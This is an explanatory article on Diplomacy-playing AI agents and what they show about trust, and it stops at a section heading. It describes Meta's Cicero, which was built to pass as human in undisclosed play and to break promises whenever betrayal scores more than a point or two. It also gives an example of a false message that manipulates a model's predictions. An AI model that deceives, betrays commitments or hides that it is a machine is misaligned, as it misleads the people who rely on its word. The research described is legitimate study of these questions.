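# Diplomacy-playing AI agents as tests of negotiation and trust between people and machines

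## How Diplomacy works and why it tests trust

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, compete for territory. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Players spend much of their time talking because nobody does well without allies, but no rule obliges them to keep their promises. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, entered a program called Cicero in an online league, where it negotiated with human players in written English.

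Experiments of this kind bear on whether people and a more skilful machine can form alliances and rely on each other's word. There is a capability gap between them, meaning a large difference in ability between two parties that must deal with each other. The weaker party may be unable to tell on its own whether a proposed plan is a trap, and then has to rely on what the other has said and done so far. Diplomacy players face that judgement every turn, but every unit on the board has the same strength, so the game leaves out much of what a capability gap could mean.

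### The board and the turn

Under the official rules, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), each player draws one of seven powers at random: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. This draw is the only element of chance. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre a power holds counts as a point and lets it keep one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three. The remaining twelve are usually captured in the first few moves, and after that a power can gain centres only by taking them from another. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

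Each turn begins with talks, in which players meet in pairs or small groups and may say anything, including lies. No agreement is binding, even a signed one. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit, and everyone reveals their orders together. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. A game year has two turns, spring and fall, and after the fall turn players add or remove units to match the number of centres they control. Because all orders take effect together, no player can wait to see whether a partner has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

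Negotiation time varies widely between formats. Players at a table get half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) collected online games in which the average season lasted nine days. Cicero's league played blitz games, an online format with short negotiation periods, and allowed five minutes for each period. People who have nine days to negotiate may trust differently from people who have five minutes, so a result from one format may not hold in the other.

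### Why nobody can manage alone

All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot push out another by itself. In an example from Niculae and colleagues, an English army in Belgium attacks a German army in the Ruhr. One against one is a standoff, so both armies stay where they are. But France has an army in Burgundy, which also borders the Ruhr, and can order it to support the English attack. The French army stays in place but adds its strength to the English one, making the attack two against one, and the German army must retreat or leave the board.

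A unit that supports another cannot move in the same turn, so France will normally want a favour in return, and much of the bargaining is about these favours. Germany can bargain too. If a second army supports the one in the Ruhr, the fight is two against two and nothing moves. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the technical supplement to Meta's account of Cicero, traces the need for alliances to these standoffs, which often leave a lone player unable to make progress.

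Suppose France promises the support but withholds it. England, counting on two against one, sends its army from Belgium towards the Ruhr. The French army holds in Burgundy, the attack fails, and England has wasted a turn and shown Germany what it was planning. If France also has a unit in Picardy, it can instead order the army in Burgundy into Belgium and support that move from Picardy. The English army, still in Belgium because its attack failed, is then outnumbered two to one and has to give up the supply centre there. If England had not trusted the promise, it could have kept the army in Belgium with support from a fleet in the North Sea, and the two-against-two tie would have saved it.

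An attack can also fail without a betrayal, because attacking a supporting unit generally cuts its support, even if the attacker gains no ground. If a German army in Munich attacks the French army in Burgundy, England's army loses French support even though France kept its word. England can tell afterwards whether France betrayed it, since everyone can read the French order.

Real betrayals look much like the invented one. Niculae and colleagues describe a German player who offered to support an Austrian ally's armies and laid out a joint plan for the following year. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," and immediately invaded German territory. The two had been good allies for most of the game, and the German player had no idea the attack was coming.

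### What the scoring rewards

Diplomacy games usually end without an outright winner. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) assembled more than 150,000 human games, of which 39.9% had a solo winner and 60.1% ended in a draw. Many tournaments stop games at a fixed date, as Cicero's games did at the end of the game year 1908, so organisers need a way to score an unfinished board.

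The most common methods for draws, according to Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, are draw-size scoring, which splits the win equally among the survivors, and sum-of-squares scoring, which Meta used for Cicero. Under sum-of-squares scoring a player's share is the square of that player's centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

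share of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

If a game stops with the seven players holding 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader gets 100/238, or 42%, compared with 14.3% if all seven shared equally. The player with five centres gets only 10.5%, despite having slightly more than the average of 4.9. Draw-size scoring would have given each of the six survivors 16.7%.

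Players can gain centres both by allying and by betraying an ally. Suppose the players with six and five centres join forces and each take one centre from the leader. Later, the stronger ally gains another by taking one from the weaker.

| Player | Before | Share | After the alliance | Share | After the betrayal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 42.0% | 8 | 28.3% | 8 | 27.8% |
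| Second | 8 | 26.9% | 8 | 28.3% | 8 | 27.8% |
| Stronger ally | 6 | 15.1% | 7 | 21.7% | 8 | 27.8% |
| Weaker ally | 5 | 10.5% | 6 | 15.9% | 5 | 10.9% |
| Fifth | 3 | 3.8% | 3 | 4.0% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Sixth | 2 | 1.7% | 2 | 1.8% | 2 | 1.7% |
| Seventh | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Both allies gain from working together, but the stronger one can gain about twice as much by betraying its ally, which leaves the weaker one almost where it began. The rest of the game discourages betrayal because the other players have seen it and, as Paquette and colleagues point out, what players see of each other's conduct affects how they deal with each other later. Some players take revenge even when it hurts their own position. A fixed last turn weakens this restraint because no one can respond afterward to what a player does on it.

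### Lies and broken commitments

When France withholds the support it promised, it breaks a commitment but may not have lied. A lie is a statement that its sender believes is false and makes in order to mislead. A broken commitment is a stated move that the speaker then does not make, whatever the reason. Much of the later argument about Cicero's honesty depends on this difference.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024), a study of Cicero's play with people, expresses the second idea as a formula. Let *a* be a move that one player tells another they will make, and let *A* be the set of orders that the first player finally submits. The value is 1 if *a* is not in *A*, meaning the commitment was broken, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on the player's beliefs or motives. If a player agrees to a move that someone else proposes, that counts as stating it themselves.

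A player can therefore break a commitment without lying, or lie without breaking one. France might promise the support in good faith, then notice an Italian threat and pull the army back to Marseilles without telling England, which breaks the commitment but isn't a lie. If France instead promises the support while planning to withhold it, then changes its mind before the orders are due, it has lied but kept its commitment. Often the two coincide, as in the official rulebook's example where Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia but orders it to stay, blocking a German army and the fleet moving up behind it.

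Many lies in Diplomacy are not about moves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations, has categories for feigned loyalty and false excuses as well as for deceptive moves. One player's false excuse was "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry". Wongkamjan and colleagues mention another kind of lie, in which a player breaks a commitment on purpose and then claims to have mistyped the order. They add that some top players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, which neither definition covers.

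To make an honest promise, a player must therefore mean it at the time and then carry it out. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, gives the same two conditions. The English army in Belgium is in the same position whichever condition France failed to meet, but the difference matters for the next turn, because an ally who changed plans under pressure may be worth trusting again.

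A program can look for broken commitments by comparing messages with orders, but identifying a lie requires knowing what the sender believed. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore asked the people in their games to label their own messages as they sent them. Players could mark anything that felt deceptive, including hedging, so the counts of lies are broader than the strict definition would allow.

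### Why researchers chose this game

Machines had beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker well before Cicero, but players of those games have nobody to cooperate with. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), Meta's main paper on Cicero, points out that communication has no value in them. In balanced games between two opponents, a program can in principle learn an unbeatable strategy by playing against itself. That guarantee disappears when the program needs human allies. They may find its habits baffling and team up with someone else, so tactical skill alone may not be enough.

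Players' interests in Diplomacy are partly shared and partly opposed. The shares in the table always add up to 100%, so the seven players cannot gain as a group, but any two can gain together by taking from the others. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, say they study the game for this mixture, because people who negotiate in real life also tend to have goals that only partly align. The prisoner's dilemma, the standard thought experiment about betrayal, has the same tension, but its two prisoners cannot speak to each other. Niculae and colleagues find that unrealistic because in real life people make promises, break them and are confronted about it afterwards.

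The other attraction is that online games preserve every message and order, so a researcher can check what a player said against what the player did. But few messages spell out everything needed to match them with an order. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark any moves expressed in 8,878 utterances from human games. About half, 4,412, expressed none ("Lemme think about your idea" is one), and only 598 included all the necessary details. The rest left something out, such as which unit would move or what exactly the two players had agreed. Comparing words with moves therefore works best for concrete promises about the coming turn and poorly for vague pledges of friendship.

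Some evidence links what players say to how well they do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from online games between people for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with larger yearly gains in supply centres, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24), and a player who is gaining centres may simply have more to discuss.

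### Silent games, and games with a hidden machine

Players call messages "press". In full-press Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before each round of moves. No-press Diplomacy has no messages, but players can still communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues explain that an unrequested support order can serve as an offer of alliance, and that players sometimes submit impossible orders purely as hints. Kramár and colleagues stress that the two versions are otherwise identical, which lets researchers see what talking adds.

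Some variants also change the players' goal. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used a full-press variant in which each player's score is the number of centres they hold beyond their number of units. There is no single winner, and the scoring rewards restraint. Results from such a variant are weak evidence about honesty under the standard rules, where a well-timed betrayal can win the game.

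It also matters what human players know about their opponents. In undisclosed play, nobody tells them that a particular opponent is an AI. In disclosed play, they know that at least one is, though not which. Meta chose undisclosed play for Cicero's league. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and Meta informed the participants after the experiments ended. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and that they expected people who knew about it to favour or shun it for being a machine. Earlier no-press experiments gave them reason to expect this, since several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

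Wongkamjan and colleagues instead told players beforehand that a computer was in the game and asked them to guess which powers it controlled. Undisclosed play can show whether a program's moves and messages are good enough to hold an alliance together while its partners take it for a person, but only disclosed play can test whether people will trust a partner they believe to be a machine.

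## Research before Cicero: human lies and agents that played in silence, 2015–2022

Before Cicero, researchers mostly studied conversation and play in Diplomacy separately. Some used records of human games to study whether players' messages show signs of betrayal and lying. Others built agents for the no-press game, in which players can't send messages.

### What players write before a betrayal

Niculae and colleagues collected 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. They identified betrayals from the players' orders. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other at least twice in a row, over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, and whoever attacked first was the betrayer. The researchers paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game. They then compared the messages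 sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still helping the betrayer.

Future betrayers wrote more cheerfully than players in lasting friendships. They were also slightly more polite than their victims and planned less. Victims used more words about the future, such as "next" and "thereafter". Shortly before the attack, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite, reversing the earlier difference. Niculae and colleagues suggest that politeness may be a cover for an attack already planned, or that a partner's rude demands may make the alliance less worth keeping.

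These signs are weak. A statistical model that used them distinguished seasons of doomed friendships from seasons of lasting ones 57% of the time, against 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues add that the victims did no better than chance, but this follows from how they chose their cases. A player who saw the attack coming and struck first would not appear in the data as a victim, so the study cannot show how often people notice in time. Older friendships were less likely to end. The chance was 35% for friendships two seasons old, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more.

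A player's orders cannot show whether a friendly message sent before a betrayal was sincere at the time, so for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues asked the players. They ran twelve games with people from the Diplomacy community and collected 17,289 messages. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it.

Only about 5% of the messages were lies. That is few for a game famous for deceit, but a player whose messages are nearly all true is more likely to be believed when it matters. Lies this rare are also hard to catch. Someone who believed every message would be right about 95% of the time but would never detect a lie. The recipients missed most of the lies, and a model that took account of the earlier conversation and of which player was stronger did nearly as well as they did. The later paper *Should I Trust You?*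 also finds that typical players struggle to recognise deceptive offers, and it tests a detector based on Cicero's estimates of what a deal is worth.

### From written rules to imitation

The early Diplomacy programs had hand-written reasoning and negotiated through a fixed set of messages rather than in ordinary language. They could propose alliances, peace treaties or particular orders. DAIDE, a framework hobbyists developed for these programs, has 14 levels of this language. A program at the lowest level is silent, while one at level 20 can propose peace, an alliance or an order. Albert, the best of the hand-written programs, could also form alliances without messages by tracking other players' behavior.

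In 2019, Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet on their collection of human games to predict what a person would order in a given position. Given the orders a player had already written that turn, it predicted the next one correctly 61% of the time. This was enough to beat hand-written programs such as Albert. In games against six copies of Albert, one DipNet won 28.9% outright, while one Albert against six DipNets won 5.8%.

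Paquette and colleagues then trained a second version further through self-play, in which the network improves by playing copies of itself. The two versions were about equally strong, but they cooperated differently. The researchers counted how many support orders went to another power's units, and called such an order effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Games | Support orders that helped another power | Share of those that were effective |
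|---|---|---|
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People offered each other support about equally often with and without messages, but three times as much of it was effective when they could talk. Some of the ineffective support in silent games probably still had a purpose, since players who can't talk also use support as a signal. DipNet had learned some coordination from human games, and self-play seems to have weakened it. The self-play version supported other powers more often, but the share of that support that was effective was only about half as large.

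In its original tests, DipNet played only against other programs. People played against it the following year, in an experiment by the Facebook team that later built Cicero, and found it easy to beat.

### Looking one turn ahead

Gray and colleagues added planning to imitation. Their agent, SearchBot, starts with a network trained on 46,148 human games. Each turn, it uses the network to list the most likely sets of orders for every power, typically five sets for each unit the power has. It then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of these orders. It evaluates each result by using the network to play two or three more turns and then estimating each power's final score.

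Between rounds it adjusts how often each power picks each set of orders, using a method called regret matching. The regret for a set of orders is the total, over all rounds so far, of how much better it would have done than the power's current mix of choices. In the next round the power picks orders *a* with probability

*p*(*a*) = max(0, regret of *a*) / sum of all positive regrets

If three options have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the power picks them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. After the last round, SearchBot draws its real orders from its own final probabilities. In two-player poker, this procedure leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Nobody had a comparable guarantee for Diplomacy, but Gray and colleagues found that the procedure worked well there too.

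SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on the website webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. The team kept fixing and improving it over the three months of play, so the score combines results from more than one version.

Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. They played 35 games against each program, with one expert facing six copies of it in each game. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNets, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network without the planning, and 5.7% against the full SearchBot, all of it from the five games as France. Planning made the agent much harder to exploit. But the expert was the only player at the table not running the same program, so the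 result is weak evidence of how expert and program would compare in games with a mix of players.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who later worked on Cicero, reviewed seven of the webDiplomacy games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. In one, SearchBot as Russia seemed to form an alliance with Turkey through its moves alone, which Goff found impressive. In the worst, SearchBot as France kept attacking Germany when it needed to stop and help Italy, and another player won outright. Gray and colleagues had noticed the same fault in other endgames. They suggest several causes, including that the network's input covers only the current board and the latest orders. It may therefore predict poorly how a player will behave after being attacked, and it has no record of who kept to an alliance five turns ago.

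### Why practice against copies is not enough

SearchBot relied on human games to predict other players' moves. Chess and Go programs had not needed human games, so an obvious next step was to build a Diplomacy agent without them.

Self-play works in a two-player game because one side's gain is always the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A program that favours rock will lose to a copy that learns to play paper, so training against copies tends to remove any habit that an opponent could exploit. A program that reaches the balanced strategy needs no information about its next opponent, because even unusual play cannot beat it on average.

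In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA that started from random play and never saw a human game. They first trained it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA was still plainly better, winning all 13 games as Austria and averaging 73% as France, the harder side. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it at least 86% of the time.

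The reasoning fails with seven players because a player's result depends on what the others do together. Suppose England and France again want to drive the German army out of the Ruhr. Without messages, they have to guess which of them will attack and which will support.

| | France supports an English attack | France attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **England attacks** | England takes the Ruhr | Both attacks fail |
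| **England supports a French attack** | Nobody attacks | France takes the Ruhr |

Either successful arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better on that turn by changing only its own orders. A group that always lets England attack will do well, and so will a group that always lets France attack. A player that moves from one group to the other will keep failing, however good its tactics. Self-play never exposes this problem because copies of one program share the same habits.

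DORA's results in the seven-player game fit this explanation. A lone DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11%, somewhat below an equal share, while a lone SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA with the same design and training method but a different random start. When one of these two played against six copies of the other, it scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone.

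Messages would make the problem worse. Bakhtin and colleagues note in the main Cicero paper that agents trained by self-play to communicate have invented language that people could not interpret. If a Diplomacy agent learned to talk only with copies of itself, nothing in its training would lead it to use English.

### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to begin self-play from a network that already imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues also tried this, and their best version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. To get that result, they had to keep using the original human-trained network to suggest moves during training, and to stop the training early, because otherwise the agent drifted away from human habits. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) had used a form of self-play designed to reduce this drift.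 Its agent was stronger than imitation alone but weaker than agents that planned ahead, like SearchBot.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent steered towards human play throughout its training. Diplodocus uses a version of piKL, the planning method later used in Cicero, to penalise plans that depart from what a person would probably do. Weakening the penalty shifts the agent from mostly imitating people to mostly seeking the highest score.

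Diplodocus varies the penalty for departing from human play. When it predicts the other players' moves, it allows for a mixture of types, from those who play by habit to those who calculate more carefully. For its own orders it uses a weak penalty, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to usual human openings. It therefore looks for a good reply to fairly human behaviour. By training this way, it also learns what a position is worth against opponents who keep playing like competent humans.

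The team tested two versions against people in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Diplodocus-High was trained with penalties that kept all players fairly close to human play, while the penalties for Diplodocus-Low let some stray much further. The team also entered DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to a fixed imitation of human players. Each game had six people and one program, and the players knew that a program was present but not which power it controlled.

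| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover people and programs that played at least five games, and they adjust for the strength of the opposition and the power each player drew. The player in second place was a person who averaged 25% over 13 games. Because the margins of error are so wide, Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or that these games alone distinguish it from BRBot. The gap was clearer in a larger test against a mixed group of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that began from human play but then trained without the penalty scored 15% in that test, so starting from human play was not enough on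 its own.

DORA had beaten top players one-on-one, but in games with six people it was no better than average. Bad play may partly explain this. Three expert players reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which, and one said DORA made avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. But they also said it handled other players badly, attacking too many neighbours at once and seeming not to expect them to turn on it. One expert wrote that DORA failed to account for vindictiveness, as when it played Turkey and repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack.

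BRBot had almost the opposite problem. It offered support to everyone, which one expert considered no better than offering it to nobody. It would still attack when it had an opportunity, so a potential ally could learn very little from its offers about what it would do next.

All three experts most wanted to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents, though they did not agree on which. Their answers are the closest these studies come to measuring whether people would want such an ally. The first expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable and "potentially exploitable", and least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, which was "very much in it for itself". The second preferred Diplodocus-High and thought Diplodocus-Low very weak. The third liked Diplodocus-Low but complained that Diplodocus-High kept pursuing its favoured alliance after the other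 player had declined. Human-like play made the agents easier to work with, but none of the experts had to rely on their preferred agent in a game.

### Players who went looking for the bot

The human players in the Diplodocus tournament had a reason to identify the program even if they had nothing against machines. At the start of a game, seven roughly equal powers must decide whom to attack first. As Bakhtin and colleagues note, "attack the bot" is a simple way to decide, and the players could all adopt it without communicating. The organisers kept every player anonymous to make this harder. They also paid people by the hour so that nobody earned more by colluding to win.

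Meta did not tell people about Cicero partly because players had tried to find and attack the program. Brown and colleagues add that these players often could not tell it from the others. Their account fits this tournament, though they do not describe the experiments in detail. It rests on players' comments and gives no count of correct guesses, so it is unknown how often players identified the program.

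The agents' scores reflect any damage these attempts did. If players sometimes identified Diplodocus and ganged up on it, its 27% understates how well it would have done among people who thought it was human. If they ganged up on the wrong power, a human player suffered instead, and Diplodocus may even have gained. The players could judge only by moves, and an agent that also had to write messages would give them far more evidence.

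## How Cicero plans its moves and writes its messages

Cicero combines a planner, much like those in Meta's silent agents, with a language model. The planner chooses an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a message that fits this intent.

Suppose Cicero is playing England and receives a message from France. Cicero predicts what every player will do, given the board and its conversations so far, and chooses its own best move. It then picks a move for France that would suit this plan and passes both moves to the language model, which writes several candidate messages. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much, and Cicero sends one of the rest. It plans again whenever it sends or receives another message. When time runs out, it plays the move from its latest plan.

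Cicero learned how people play and talk from webDiplomacy, the site where SearchBot had played. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used 125,261 games from the site. Players exchanged 12.9 million messages in the 40,408 games that included dialogue.

### Predicting the other players

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player might take in a given situation. Cicero starts from an anchor policy, learned from human games, that predicts what a human would do. The silent agents' anchors used only the board and recent orders, while Cicero's also uses the conversation. If France has just promised to support an English attack, the anchor will usually give that support order a higher probability.

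An agent that relied on this prediction alone would be easy to fool. Brown and colleagues show a position in which the imitation model gives England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives it an 85% chance of sending the army to Belgium, as Russia wants. People normally write such messages after a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one.

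Cicero corrects for this with piKL, the planning method behind Diplodocus. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which assumes that people play partly from habit and partly by looking for good moves. The paper includes some evidence for this from chess. Adding planning to models that imitate human players raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900. It made almost no difference for players rated about 1100, as one would expect if stronger players plan more. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

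### The piKL calculation

piKL assumes that each player chooses the policy π that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ · *D*(π ‖ τ)

Here *u*(π) is the policy's expected value, given what the others will probably do, and τ is the anchor policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from τ. It is the average of log(π/τ) over the player's actions, weighted by how often π chooses each one. The anchor strength λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

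In the attack on the Ruhr, France has promised to support the English army coming from Belgium. Suppose the anchor gives an 80% chance that France keeps its promise and a 20% chance that it attacks Belgium instead. Supporting is worth 0.30 to France and attacking is worth 0.50. At λ = 0.1, three possible French policies compare as follows.

| French policy | Expected value | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
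| Same as the anchor: 80% support, 20% attack | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 |
| Always attack | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| 35% support, 65% attack | 0.430 | 0.048 | 0.382 |

The mixed policy in the last row is the best available, and piKL can find it in one step. It multiplies each action's anchor probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

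new probability of *a* ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

*Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* given the current prediction of what the others will do. The weight for support is 0.8 × *e*³ = 16.1 and the weight for attack is 0.2 × *e*⁵ = 29.7, so the probability of attack is 29.7 / 45.8, or 65%. At λ = 1 the weights are 1.08 and 0.33, and the probability of attack is only 23%, close to the anchor's 20%.

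One step is not enough, because England will also respond to what it expects France to do. piKL therefore updates the players' policies repeatedly and averages the results. After round *t* the prediction is

π*ₜ* = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) · π*ₜ*₋₁ + (1/*t*) · (the new policy from round *t*)

Suppose that after the first round England looks more likely to defend Belgium, which lowers the value of a French attack to 0.35. At λ = 0.1, the probability of an attack is 29% in the second update and averages 47% over the two rounds. Cicero runs 256 rounds for each opponent.

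Like Diplodocus, Cicero allows for a mixture of player types. It uses six anchor strengths from 0.001 to 0.3, all equally likely. Each value of λ is the gain that makes a player about 2.7 times more inclined towards the better move. The gap of 0.20 in the example is larger than an average player's entire score, so a gap of 0.02 is more realistic. With the same anchor, one update then gives:

| λ | 0.0010 | 0.0031 | 0.0098 | 0.031 | 0.096 | 0.30 |
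|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that France attacks | 100% | 99% | 66% | 32% | 24% | 21% |

The 57% is an average over two possible versions of France, one that will almost certainly attack and one that will probably keep its word. A good move for England has to work reasonably well against both. Bakhtin and colleagues, who introduced this mixture for Diplodocus, suggest that it works better against different playing styles than a single λ does.

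On the first turn, Cicero multiplies every λ by ten to stay closer to human openings, as Diplodocus did. It also raises λ when the outcome of a position is very uncertain, because the team had noticed that people seemed less sensitive to small differences in value then.

### Deciding whom to believe

Cicero predicts a player's moves by considering what people usually do after similar conversations and whether that player would gain by doing something else. A promise therefore affects its predictions more when it suits the speaker's interests. Cicero has no separate step for judging whether a message is a lie.

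Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, proposes to end a fight with England. If England agrees and offers to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts a roughly 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. In a third version, England agrees only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would leave France too exposed.

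Conversations are private, so Cicero also has to account for what each player knows. If it tells Austria about a planned move to Venice, France can't react to that message. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each opponent, using only its conversation with that opponent. In each run, it draws likely orders for the other five players from a policy that ignores messages.

Predicting players separately creates another problem, because they make agreements with each other that Cicero can't see. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany has promised to support a French move into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. If the two are equally likely, separate predictions would have Germany supporting the wrong move half the time. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to combinations whose orders tend to occur together.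 In this example, the matching orders would get a weight of 2 and the mismatched ones a weight of 0.

A power with several units has far too many possible sets of orders to examine, so Cicero plans with a short list of 35 for each player. The candidates come from the anchor and from self-play, which can turn up good moves that people rarely make. Cicero keeps the candidates to which the anchor gives the highest probability, so a strong move that looks very strange after the conversation may be left off the list.

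### What a position is worth

The values in these calculations are expected shares of the final score, so 0.01 is one percentage point. Cicero works out the position that would result from a set of orders and uses a neural network to estimate each player's share from that position. The network learned this through human-like self-play, as in Diplodocus.

Simulating conversations for millions of training positions would have taken too much computation, so the team trained the network without them. But players who talk coordinate their moves, and a network that didn't account for this would misjudge many positions. The team therefore kept self-play close to the combinations of orders that people play together, rather than to each player's habits separately. In simulated games against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using the resulting values scored 55%, while one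 using values trained by Diplodocus's older method scored 47%. Against planning agents that acted independently, the older method did better, scoring 26% to the new method's 22%.

The network takes the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. It therefore gives the same value to two positions with the same units, centres and recent orders, even if Cicero broke a promise to reach one of them.

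### Choosing a move

Once it has predicted the other players, Cicero picks the set of orders *a* with the highest total of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log τ(*a*)

The first term is the expected value of the move. The second favours moves that a person would be likely to make after the same conversation, including any promises Cicero made in it. Only the second term directly rewards keeping a promise, and it is small.

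Suppose Cicero is now playing France and has promised England the support from Burgundy. The anchor makes keeping the promise 90 times as likely as attacking Belgium. This gives support an advantage of 0.003 × log 90 = 0.0135, so Cicero will still attack if it expects to gain more than 1.35 percentage points of the final score by doing so. In the earlier scoring example, the weaker ally lost 5 points when it lost a single centre. Even if keeping the promise were 1,000 times as likely as attacking, the advantage would be only 2.1 points.

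Cicero, like Diplodocus, ties its own moves less closely to human play than the moves it predicts for most opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this lets conversation shape its predictions about other players while leaving it free to reject a poor move that people would usually make. In a public Q&A, Noam Brown, writing for the team as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score and falls back on human-like play when every option is equally good. For instance, when it is certain to lose, it may retaliate against whoever attacked it.

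Cicero's promises usually match its plan when it makes them, because the language model receives the move that Cicero currently intends to play. A later message or a new prediction can create a conflict by making another move look better. The old promise is then worth a point or two at most.

### From a plan to an intent

The intent for a message starts with Cicero's planned move. The planner picks a single move for Cicero rather than a mixture of moves, so that its messages and orders are less likely to differ. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real plan makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate. It also means Cicero may tell a player about a planned attack on that player's territory.

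Cicero then chooses a move to request from the recipient. To find one the recipient might plausibly accept, it considers only moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely move, and it picks the one that is best for Cicero. Suppose Cicero estimates a 50% chance that France will hold, a 30% chance that it will support England and a 4% chance that it will retreat. The cut-off is 5%, so Cicero can ask France to hold or to support England, but not to retreat. The move must also pass the same test in a second model, which predicts the moves people would discuss at that point in the conversation.

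The intent also includes moves for later turns, up to the next round of movement. To save time, Cicero generates these moves with a model that imitates human players, without planning them.

Changing the intent can change the message completely. In one opening position, Cicero, playing England, intends to land an army in Belgium with French help, and the language model writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the intent is to land in Norway and help France into Belgium, the message offers France support for its move into Belgium.

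### Teaching the language model to follow intents

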